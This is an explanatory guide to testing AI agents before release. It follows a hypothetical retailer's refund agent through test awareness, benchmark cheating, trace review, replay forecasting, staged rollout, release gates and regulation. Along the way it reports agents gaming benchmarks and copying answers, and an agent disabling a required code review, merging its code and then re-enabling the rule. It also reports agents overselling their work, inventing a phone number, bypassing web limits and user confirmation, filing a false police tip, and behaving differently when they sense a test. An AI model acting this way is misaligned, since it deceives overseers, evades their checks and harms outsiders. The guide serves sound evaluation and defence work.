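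The effect of test awareness also differs in direction between models. The 2025 study *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* made models less aware of testing by altering their internal activity. Compliance with harmful requests in realistic scenarios then rose from 20% to 42% for Qwen3 but fell from 36% to 29% for QwQ. A model that recognises a test may obey a harmful request because it assumes that nothing in the test is real.

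A model's behaviour also varies with the apparent purpose of a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and found that the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning referred to a possible test of its abilities than when it referred to a possible test of its limits. A single rate of "awareness" would combine these opposite cases.

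Reviewers can calculate the worst-case effect of the test awareness they detect by counting each affected pass as a failure. Suppose the refund agent passes 285 of 300 runs and its traces mention testing in 12 of those passes (invented figures). Counting the 12 as failures lowers the pass rate only from 95% to 91%. For a hard gate, however, 12 doubtful passes could change the result. The calculation also leaves out awareness that never appears in the trace, which the studies of internal activity suggest is common.

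These studies mostly used open-weight models, specially trained models or prompts about harmful behaviour, so they do not show how much awareness of being tested would change the behaviour of an agent that handles refunds.

### Defences and their costs

Private tasks are the main protection against contamination. OpenAI recommends original tasks that experts write privately, but calls the approach resource-intensive. Another option is to keep collecting tasks and test each model only on those created after its training data ends, but scores on old and new tasks may not be comparable.

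The retailer could keep 200 fixed cases and replace the other 100 every quarter. If the agent passed 96% of the fixed cases and 88% of the new ones (invented figures), the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 1 to 15 points. The gap might exist because the team tuned the agent to the fixed cases, or because the new cases are harder. Running a version from before any tuning on both sets would help separate these explanations.

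Isolation keeps answers and graders out of the agent's reach. In SWE-bench Pro V2, the agent can contact only the server that runs its model, and the grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the task. Using a fresh copy exposed runs in which agents had faked missing software components and the original environment had accepted them. It does not catch every forgery inside the submitted changes, so Dan and colleagues inspect the changes separately.

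Blocking the internet can make a test less realistic. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but allows software installation and selected websites in security tests. The refund agent needs only its own tools, so the retailer would lose little by blocking the internet during tests.

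Repaired benchmarks also need further testing. BenchJack's repeated attacks and fixes reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, but other benchmarks had deeper design flaws. Even the repaired ones may contain flaws that BenchJack cannot find. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, describes leaks in all four agent benchmarks it used. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that fixing the first leak exposed further shortcuts, and that changing the benchmark could not prevent some of them.

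Explicit rules help prevent cheating that technical barriers cannot block. CAISI found that some of its instructions did not ban looking up answers, while another was so broad that it banned legitimate research. It now recommends stating all the rules that evaluators will enforce, and no others. But a rule that appears only in the test prompt makes the tested system different from the deployed one. If the retailer tells the agent in the test not to alter customer records, it should include the same instruction in the live prompt.

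Reviewing traces takes time, so CAISI uses models to find suspicious runs and people to confirm them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models receive the trace, the score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases where the average rating is at least 5. Knowing the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, but the review system must stay separate from the agent because it holds the answers.

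Reviewers who read traces one at a time can miss a pattern across them. A single refund may look normal even if the agent handled 50 different claims with the same suspicious sequence of actions. To find such patterns, DebugML uses Meerkat, a tool that groups similar traces and searches the groups. According to Superconductor, a software vendor, DebugML's audit found thousands of cases of cheating across at least 28 benchmark submissions.

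Tasks drawn from real use should give the agent fewer reasons to suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. For the retailer, a believable request therefore matters more than an elaborate imitation of its website. The main drawback of using real tasks is having to remove customers' personal data first.

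Telling the agent that a case is real is less dependable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested a model trained to produce a particular marker during evaluations. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect.

### What a clean review shows

AISI's staff read the traces behind all its published capability results, and to AISI's knowledge no model has cheated in them without being caught. But reviewers can miss kinds of shortcut they don't recognise, so a review that finds no cheating does not prove that none occurred.

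The retailer can measure part of this risk by adding traces with known shortcuts to the review. If it added 40 such traces and the reviewers caught them all, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would still be about 7%, and that bound would apply only to similar shortcuts.

Trace review also cannot rule out memorisation, because an agent that knows the answer may write an ordinary solution. It cannot rule out test awareness either, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

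METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also find more serious problems. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far less misconduct, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Shortcuts in a private suite

A retailer's unpublished refund cases are unlikely to be in a model's training data. They can still leak if staff post them online, or if a vendor receives the failed cases and uses them to improve its agent. The retailer's engineers can cause a similar problem by rewriting the prompt until every known case passes. The retailer should therefore keep some cases hidden from both the vendor and the engineers, and use them only for release decisions. Once the team has used a failure from this set to change the agent, that case belongs in the ordinary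 regression tests.

Keeping tests private does much less to prevent shortcuts. In its own coding tests, Superconductor found signs of cheating in 20 of 30 runs with Grok 4.5. Agents could find the completed feature in the project's records and copy it. The refund suite would have the same weakness if staff's past decisions remained in the test database, because the agent could copy them instead of applying the policy.

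Testers can check directly for cheating by setting tasks that an agent cannot complete legitimately. CAISI's *Background* cites research that altered coding tasks so that an agent could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The retailer could include a customer claim that its agent cannot properly settle because the identity service is unavailable. The agent should pass the case to staff. If it records the customer as verified and pays, it has taken a shortcut that it could also take in live use.

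The retailer can check whether the agent recognises tests by running 200 requests twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with believable names, dates and order numbers. Suppose ten requests pass only with the signs and two pass only without them. If the signs had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so they probably improve the agent's behaviour. Even if the results are the same, the agent may still recognise the test from something both versions share, such as a simulated customer who always answers within a second.

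## Checking test scores against live use

Predictive validity is how well test results forecast performance in live use. Sound tasks and accurate graders make a good forecast more likely, but checking the forecast requires comparing it with live results.

### Recording a forecast and checking it

Before release, the retailer records the success rate it expects in each stratum and how it will measure the live rate, and changes neither afterwards. After release, reviewers judge a random sample of live requests from each stratum, using the test's definition of a correct result. If the test counted an unnecessary transfer to staff as a failure and the live review did not, the two rates would differ even if the agent behaved the same way in both.

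The table compares the invented test results from earlier with invented live results from 400 common, 200 rare and 200 high-harm requests.

| Stratum | Forecast success rate | Live success rate | Forecast failures a week | Live failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97% | 97% | 270 | 270 |
| Rare | 88% | 72% | 108 | 252 |
| High-harm | 70% | 68% | 30 | 32 |
| Overall, weighted | 95.9% | 94.5% | 408 | 554 |

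The overall rate is less than two points below the forecast, but rare requests fail more than twice as often as forecast. The 95% interval for the gap on rare requests is about 7 to 25 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The forecast looks accurate for high-harm requests, although the samples are too small to rule out a gap of more than ten points.

Choosing the version with the highest test score can make that score too optimistic as a forecast of live use. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 95%, and each runs its own random sample of 300 cases. The highest of the ten scores will average almost 97%, so a retailer that releases that version should expect a lower success rate in live use. Running the chosen version on new cases gives a fairer forecast.

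The retailer also never learns how the versions it rejected would have performed with customers. If every version it released scored between 94% and 97%, their test scores may barely correlate with their live results, even if the test is good at separating competent agents from bad ones.

### Why live results differ from tests

Live requests may differ in kind from the test cases. A new supplier might send out hundreds of faulty kettles, or a sale might bring in customers who have never returned anything before. The retailer can see how much of the gap between the test and live rates comes from a changed mix of requests by recalculating the test's overall rate, weighting each stratum by its share of live requests. Any gap that remains comes from chance, differences within the strata or the agent's behaviour.

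Real customers also react to the agent. They leave halfway through, answer a different question from the one it asked, or change their story after a refusal. An agent that recognises tests may also behave differently with real customers.

The systems around the agent also change. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes an automated system whose customer-profile service began to time out. The software filled in stored or default values, and the system wrongly approved some requests while its logs recorded no failures. In another case, the same access request got different decisions depending on whether it came through a website or a direct software connection. These are one engineer's examples and do not show how common such faults are, but they suggest that the retailer should test its agent with incomplete records, since a test database usually returns complete ones.

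Live tasks can last longer than test tasks. A test conversation might end after ten messages, while a real customer may come back three times in two weeks. If the agent recorded the wrong delivery date on the first day, it may rely on that date each time the customer returns.

People also work around the agent, which can make it look better than it is. Customers with difficult claims may learn to ask for a person immediately, leaving the agent with easier ones. Staff may correct wrong refunds without reporting them. The retailer should therefore count transfers and corrections alongside the agent's success rate.

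### From replay to full release

An organisation can move from the laboratory to full release in stages, each of which exposes more customers to the agent.

| Stage | What it can show | Main risk | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | How a new version responds to real messages | Leaks of customers' data | How customers would have answered a different message |
| Shadow run | How the agent handles current requests and systems | An action takes effect by mistake | How customers respond to the agent |
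| Supervised pilot | How customers and staff work with the agent | Staff approve errors out of habit | How the agent performs without supervision |
| Small random share | How often the agent fails on its own | Some customers bear the failures | Rare harms and slow consequences |
| Randomised comparison | Whether the agent does better than the existing process | Many more customers bear the failures | Effects that spread between the groups |

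### Replay and OpenAI's forecasts

In replay, the team cuts a past conversation after one of the customer's messages and has the new version of the agent write the next step. After that step, the rest of the stored conversation may no longer fit. For example, if the old version asked which item was broken and the customer replied "the kettle", that reply does not answer a new version that asks for a photograph instead. A simulated customer can continue the conversation, but the test is then partly a simulation. Tools raise the same problem, because the records contain no response to a lookup that the old version never made.

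Replay can still forecast how often a model will misbehave in certain ways. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with live behaviour at OpenAI. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, with identifying details removed. For each forecast, an unreleased model wrote the next reply in conversations with an earlier model, and a grading model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader checked the model's replies in live use.

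For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze the forecasts before looking at the live measurements, although the method included an update made after the model's release. They described the size of each miss as a ratio:

error factor = the larger of (forecast rate / live rate) and (live rate / forecast rate)

Most replay forecasts across three releases were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. In 13 comparable cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while a test made of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

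However, replay did not clearly beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Replay's estimates were closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. They did better in the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer in eight of those 11. The retailer should make the same comparison, because a test that predicts no better than the last version's live results adds little to a forecast.

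The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For the retailer, an accurate copy of its live tools may therefore matter more than the latest requests, at least while the agent's job stays the same.

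Replayed conversations also rarely looked like tests. A model asked to pick out tests flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of live ones, compared with at least 98.9% of cases from conventional evaluations.

The main forecasts covered single replies and left out business customers, coding work and conversations with attachments, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent completes a task. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, another model simulated the tools' responses. A model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones at first mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Realistic replay of tool use therefore looks feasible, though it does not guarantee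 an accurate forecast.

Using the same grader before and after release can hide its errors. If it misses half of all violations both times, the forecast and the live rate will agree, but both will be half the true rate. People should check a sample of the grader's verdicts from each period. Replay can also miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

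An organisation without records of its own can replay public conversations, but the results are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Shadow runs and supervised pilots

In a shadow run, staff handle each request as usual while the scaffold only records what the agent would have done. This tests the agent on current requests and data.

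A shadow run, like replay, can't show how the customer would have answered the agent's own questions, because the customer is talking to a member of staff. The fairest comparison is often between the agent's final decision and the staff member's, once the staff member has gathered all the facts, but this doesn't test how well the agent gathers them.

Comparing the agent's decisions with those of staff shows where they differ but not who was right, and both may be wrong even where they agree. Suppose they disagree on 800 of 10,000 requests in a week. Reviewers could determine the correct decision for all 800, then check a random 200 of the 9,200 on which the two agreed. If four of the 200 were wrong, the agent and staff probably made the same error on about 184 requests that week, all of which reviewers would miss if they checked only the disagreements.

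In a supervised pilot, the agent talks to customers, but an employee approves each payment before it goes out. The retailer can see for the first time whether customers understand the agent's questions and accept its refusals. If employees approve only payments, any misleading message from the agent still reaches the customer.

Supervisors also miss errors, especially if the agent is usually right. The retailer can estimate how many they miss by inserting known errors and cancelling any that staff approve. Suppose staff correct 30 of the agent's 1,000 decisions and catch 30 of 40 inserted errors. They probably miss about a quarter of the agent's own errors too, so the agent probably made about 40 in total. This estimate would be too low if the inserted errors were easier to spot than the agent's own. All these figures are invented.

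### Random release and randomised comparison

The next stage gives the agent a small share of requests to handle alone. The software should choose the requests at random, because staff may send the agent the easy ones. It should also assign requests by customer rather than by message, so that someone who writes twice about the same kettle gets the same process both times.

If the refund agent received 1% of requests, it would handle about 100 a week. If each request led to at most one payment, the agent could pay out no more than $20,000 a week. After four weeks, the retailer could estimate a success rate near 95% to within about two percentage points. But at this volume, the agent would have received only about four high-harm requests, far too few to check the forecast for them.

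A randomised comparison randomly assigns some customers to the agent and others to staff, then measures the same outcomes in both groups. The retailer might compare correct decisions, cost, waiting time and repeat contacts. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck probably comes from how the customers were served. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the agent's effect from that of a busy season or a new returns policy.

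Even random assignment can mislead if one group affects the other. When the agent takes half the requests, staff have more time for the rest and may make fewer mistakes than usual. Fraudsters may open new accounts until they reach the agent, which would make it look worse. Some outcomes also arrive late, such as a bank's fraud report months after the refund.

### Misconduct in real coding sessions

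Researchers can also measure how often agents misbehave in live use. In 2026, one team examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from a public collection and the team's own work. The team had Claude Opus 5 judge each session against written rules and GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every verdict of severe misconduct. They also checked samples by hand and revised the rules several times.

In 1.9% of sessions, the team found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. In 1.8%, it found severe "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. One agent switched off a rule that required someone to review its code, merged the code into the main version, then switched the rule back on.

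These rates do not apply to coding agents in general. One user's sessions contained almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. Many other sessions had no check to evade. For the same reason, the retailer should calculate a violation rate only from requests to which the rule applies. The team also focused on avoiding false alarms, so its judge may have missed cases, particularly those where an agent left something out.

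The study measured live behaviour without an earlier forecast, so it does not show whether any test would have predicted these rates. It also cannot rank the models fairly, because they worked on different tasks for different users.

### Open-world evaluations

Some jobs are too long and varied to test with a large set of cases. For these, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting and closely reading its traces. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The boundary with ordinary benchmarks is loose, and the paper includes some long tasks in closed environments.

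In the first test, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. After two dry runs, the agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules, a required approval or a software crash, and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

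A pass-or-fail score would have left out much of what the traces showed. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, and nobody noticed until a later review. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

The success shows that an agent can do this job with a little help, but not how often it would succeed. Even if we ignore the help, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend such tests as early warnings of what agents may soon do, not as a way to rank them. The agent also knew that it was in a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

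They recommend stating in advance what a success would prove, recording every intervention, publishing the traces and reporting the cost. They also suggest having a second agent watch for problems during the run, because reading the traces afterwards is too late to prevent harm. The retailer could use the method on one complicated claim, such as a $450 order that arrived in three parcels, to find faults worth testing for in its regular suite.

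### Whether field tests can replace benchmarks

Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, argue that no benchmark can replace tests in a real setting. Their article reports on an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 specialists, organised by Brookings, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. An agent keeps reacting to people and software, so a closed test cannot contain everything it will meet. A field test can also show how the agent fits into an organisation's routines, including obstacles that test authors did not anticipate. They add that current simulations of people are poor substitutes for real people. If scores do not predict live behaviour, a certificate based on them has little evidence behind it.

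The article presents the participants' reasoning but doesn't measure how far test scores differ from field results. OpenAI's forecasts provide some measurements of that difference. They support the workshop's concern, because replaying real conversations badly underestimated one kind of misconduct. But they also show that tests before release can predict many changes in live behaviour.

The main objection to field tests is that they are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Tabassi and colleagues themselves warn that the cost limits who can run them. Kapoor and colleagues add that websites and other live systems change, so results from the same test a year later may not be comparable. A team like Meta's, which reruns its suite many times a day, could not run a month-long pilot after every change. A field test of a refund agent that fails to detect impostors would also send them real money,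 while a benchmark can find the same fault using made-up cases.

The retailer therefore needs both the suite, which it can run after every change, and occasional field tests to check how well the suite predicts live results, especially when the agent takes on new work. If the agent handles rare requests much worse in the field than in the suite, as in the invented results above, the team should add cases like the failed ones to the suite.

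### Why tests with live access need limits

Agents can harm outsiders during a test that gives them access to real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

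On 18 July, in a test unrelated to crime or hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a police form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic told the police almost twelve weeks later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

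Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In separate hacking tests by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A harmless task is not enough protection, because a real website processes a test submission like any other. Testers also cannot rely on an instruction to stop before submitting. In another case Anderson reports, a model submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped first. Testers should enforce the limits in software that the agent cannot change, with a short list of permitted sites and a block on sending data anywhere else. "Read-only" access needs the same protection, since the models used link shorteners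 to get around a tool meant only to fetch pages.

For the refund agent's shadow run, it is safest to use a payment tool that can't reach the real payment system, so that a mistake in the scaffold can't move money. The retailer should also set an alarm for any attempt to contact an outside system and name someone who can stop the run immediately.

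## Using test results to decide on release

An organisation cannot use test results to decide whether to release an agent until it has decided which results are good enough. A release gate is a rule, set in advance, for which results an agent must achieve before it gets more users, access or autonomy. An analyst at the research firm Forrester describes a spate of calls with organisations that had launched agents without testing them. An organisation that tests its agent but sets no gate may do little better, because almost any score can look acceptable once managers have announced a launch date.

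*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes how an organisation gets from a risk assessment to a decision. The organisation decides which harms are unacceptable, turns them into measurable requirements with thresholds, and tests a fixed version of the system. It then uses the results to decide whether to release or block the agent, change its autonomy, send more cases to people or reverse an update.

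### Setting gates by severity and autonomy

Staff also make ordinary errors, so the release requirement for these errors can be relative to staff performance. The hypothetical retailer requires its refund agent's success rate to be no more than five percentage points below that of staff.

For serious harm, the release gate should use the upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate. If 300 random runs produce no unverified payments, that upper end is 0.99%, or about 99 unverified payments a week.

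Other industries set stricter limits for worse failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, so aircraft makers also have to rely on safe design.

How much testing an agent needs depends on how much it can do without a person. For payments to unverified people, the retailer can calculate a pessimistic weekly loss:

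*W* = *N* × *u* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

Here *N* is the number of requests the agent handles each week, *u* is the upper bound on the rate of such payments, *c* is the share of those payments that human approval stops, and *L* is the payment limit. *u* must come from tests on the kind of request the agent will handle.

Suppose the retailer estimates that its staff make ten such payments a week, costing up to $2,000, and sets the same limit for the agent. Suppose also that staff who approve payments stop three-quarters of the bad ones. All the figures for the retailer in this section are invented.

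| What the agent may do | Requests a week | Payment limit | Test runs needed, all without a violation | Pessimistic weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose payments that staff must approve | 1,000 | $200 | 300 random requests | $495 |
| Pay small claims alone | 4,000 | $50 | 300 small claims | $1,980 |
| Pay all claims up to $200 alone | 10,000 | $200 | 3,000 random requests | $2,000 |

The agent must also pass the five-point quality gate before it may pay anyone without approval.

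Gates can also apply to single actions or groups of users. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that can read files freely but by default needs approval to edit them. It also reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only GovTech's own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech built central logging and tested further safeguards before starting to extend access to other agencies.

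### The refund agent's results

The agent narrowly fails the quality gate because the lower bound from its earlier non-inferiority test against staff was −5.2 points. In a separate test of 300 random requests, it never paid an unverified person.

The retailer has four options. It can keep using staff alone, run a pilot in which staff approve the agent's payments, let the agent pay only claims of up to $50, or release it fully. To compare them, the retailer makes these assumptions:

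- Staff cost $2 per request, and the agent costs $0.36, including the cases it passes to staff.
- In the pilot, checking each of the agent's requests costs another $1.
- An ordinary failure costs $15. Staff fail on 7% of requests and the agent on 9%, whatever the size of the claim.
- A payment to an unverified person costs the full payment limit, in addition to any ordinary failure cost.
- Staff handle every request that the agent does not, and make one unverified payment per 1,000 requests.

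The expected weekly loss below includes the cost of handling requests as well as the cost of errors.

| Option | Expected loss if the agent makes no unverified payments | Expected loss at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse release and keep staff | $32,500 | $32,500 |
| Pilot with human approval | $31,960 | $32,455 |
| Agent pays claims of up to $50 | $26,340 | $31,270 |
| Full release | $17,100 | $36,900 |

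Full release is the cheapest option if the agent makes no unverified payments and the most expensive if it makes 99 a week. It would cost the same as keeping staff if the agent made 77 unverified payments a week, a rate of 0.77%. 300 clean runs are not enough to rule out that rate.

The $50 limit has the lowest loss at the upper bound, but it fails both gates. Only about 120 of the 300 random test requests were small claims, so the upper bound for small claims is about 2.5%. At that rate, payments to unverified people could reach $4,930 a week, more than twice the retailer's limit.

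The pilot is the only form of release that passes the gates. It costs about the same as keeping staff, but it shows the retailer how the agent handles 1,000 live requests a week. Even if the approvers stopped only a quarter of the bad payments, the pessimistic loss from such payments would be $1,485, still within the limit.

Software must enforce the approval step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed user confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. It also suggests tracking how often approvers reject actions and how long they take, since very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean that they approve out of habit.

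### Why savings must not offset a failed safety limit

The $50 limit looks attractive because the agent saves more in wages than the retailer would lose in bad payments. A single release score would have the same problem, since high marks for speed and accuracy could offset payments to impostors. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their reliability average for a similar reason.

The harm also often falls on people who don't benefit from the savings. The retailer saves on wages, while a thief may receive a customer's refund or home address, and the table includes only the payment.

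The $2,000 limit trades safety for money, since the retailer could demand a limit of zero. The retailer makes that trade before anyone knows how much a particular agent would save, and its fraud and legal staff can help set the limit. If the retailer could reconsider the limit whenever an agent failed it, the limit would have no effect.

### Which extra test could change the choice

The retailer needs two more results before it can let the agent pay small claims on its own. It could first repeat the quality comparison, giving staff and the agent the same new requests and deciding in advance how many to use.

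The retailer also needs the agent to handle about 180 more small claims without an unverified payment, bringing the total to 300. If the agent's true violation rate is 0.05%, it has a 91% chance of making no unverified payments in these additional claims. The expected weekly loss at the upper bound would then be $28,320, about $4,100 less than in the pilot, which is worth a few hundred test runs.

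Full release would require another 2,700 clean runs on random requests. At the same violation rate of 0.05%, the agent would make five unverified payments a week, half as many as staff, but would have only a 26% chance of passing, so the retailer might reject a good agent. The pilot's 1,000 requests a week can supply part of this evidence if they are a random sample and a program checks every payment the agent proposes, including those that staff reject.

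Changing the system may take less work than testing it further. If the payment tool itself enforces the identity rule, as IMDA advises for higher-risk actions, the retailer needs far fewer tests of that rule. It would still need to test whether impostors can pass the identity check and whether the agent responds correctly when the tool rejects a payment.

### Who decides and who may object

Someone needs to be responsible for the test thresholds an agent must meet before release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* argues that engineers alone should not own evaluation, because the thresholds determine how much risk the whole organisation takes. In IMDA's example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, a business owner is accountable for the agent's use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and a separate team builds and monitors the agent.

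At the retailer, the head of refunds could decide whether to release the agent, and the heads of fraud and legal could each block the release if the agent failed a critical gate or they disputed the evidence. The testers should send their results to all three at the same time, so that the engineers who built the agent cannot choose which results they see.

The retailer also needs a rule for exceptions. A more senior manager might allow an agent to miss a gate for ordinary errors, as long as the manager gives a written reason, adds safeguards and sets an end date for the exception. Nobody should be able to waive a critical gate for one release. If the retailer decides a critical gate is wrong, it should change the gate for all later releases and test the agent again on new cases.

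Counting the exceptions is also useful. If six of the last ten releases needed one, either the threshold is unrealistic or managers are ignoring it.

### The decision record

A decision record lets someone who was not at the meeting see what the retailer approved and why. The record for the refund agent might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Start a pilot with 1,000 random requests a week. Refuse full release. |
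| Claim | During the pilot, payments to unverified people will cost at most $2,000 a week. |
| System version | Dated versions of the model, scaffold, prompts, refund policy and tools, with a $200 payment limit |
| Evidence | No unverified payments in 300 random runs (upper bound 0.99%). Success rate of 91% for the agent and 93% for staff, with a lower bound of −5.2 points on the difference. |
| Known gaps | No tests with fraudsters who keep trying, and no measurement of how many bad payments approvers miss |
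| Conditions | Staff approve each payment in the payment software. If no approver is available, the agent cannot pay. |
| People | The head of refunds decided. The head of fraud asked for tests with persistent fraudsters before any wider release. No exceptions. |
| Expiry | Eight weeks after the start, or as soon as any listed version changes |

The European Commission's *Annex IV*, part of the EU's AI Act, is a longer, legal model. It lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must keep, including the system's version, the reasons its performance metrics are appropriate, its expected accuracy for the groups it will affect, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The list does not include an expiry date for the release decision. The retailer should add one, because a temporary approval that nobody reviews can become permanent.

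### What current rules require

Few current rules would legally require the retailer to test its refund agent before release.

| Rule | Who it covers | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: testing of high-risk systems | Providers | Not yet |
| EU AI Act: duties when using high-risk systems | Deployers | Not yet |
| EU AI Act: transparency | Providers and deployers of certain systems | Yes, since 2 August 2026, with a later date for some existing systems |
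| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Yes, but only for agencies |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that choose to adopt it | Only if a contract requires it |

The EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so providers have to choose and defend their own.

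These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Ordinary refunds don't appear to fall under any of these, but an agent that also decided which customers could pay in instalments might count as assessing credit.

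A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A retailer that builds its own agent is both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and generally keep logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. The transparency rules matter sooner for a refund agent with customers in the EU, because those customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system.

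**United States.** *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* explains that NIST's voluntary framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much evaluation is enough. It finds the same approach in Food and Drug Administration guidance, which ties the evidence a company needs to how it will use the AI system and sets no fixed performance threshold.

Federal agencies have stricter rules for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires them to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system but must justify the waiver in writing.

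**Singapore.** The government's launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance. The framework recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policy, uses the right tools and handles errors. It also recommends repeating the tests in a setting close to live use, then releasing the agent gradually.

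IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Applied strictly, this would rule out an agent that pays refunds without approval. But the framework also describes agents that need approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, which would allow the retailer's $50 limit.

**AIUC-1** is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A certificate can help a retailer choose a vendor, but it does not replace tests on the retailer's own cases.

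### How independent the review should be

The retailer's own testers know its systems and can read every trace, but their managers may want the agent released. An outside reviewer has less reason to please those managers, although the retailer still pays the reviewer and controls what the reviewer sees.

Outside testers can help even with a single narrow question. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, would reveal data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. Knovel used seven user accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about restricted areas. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

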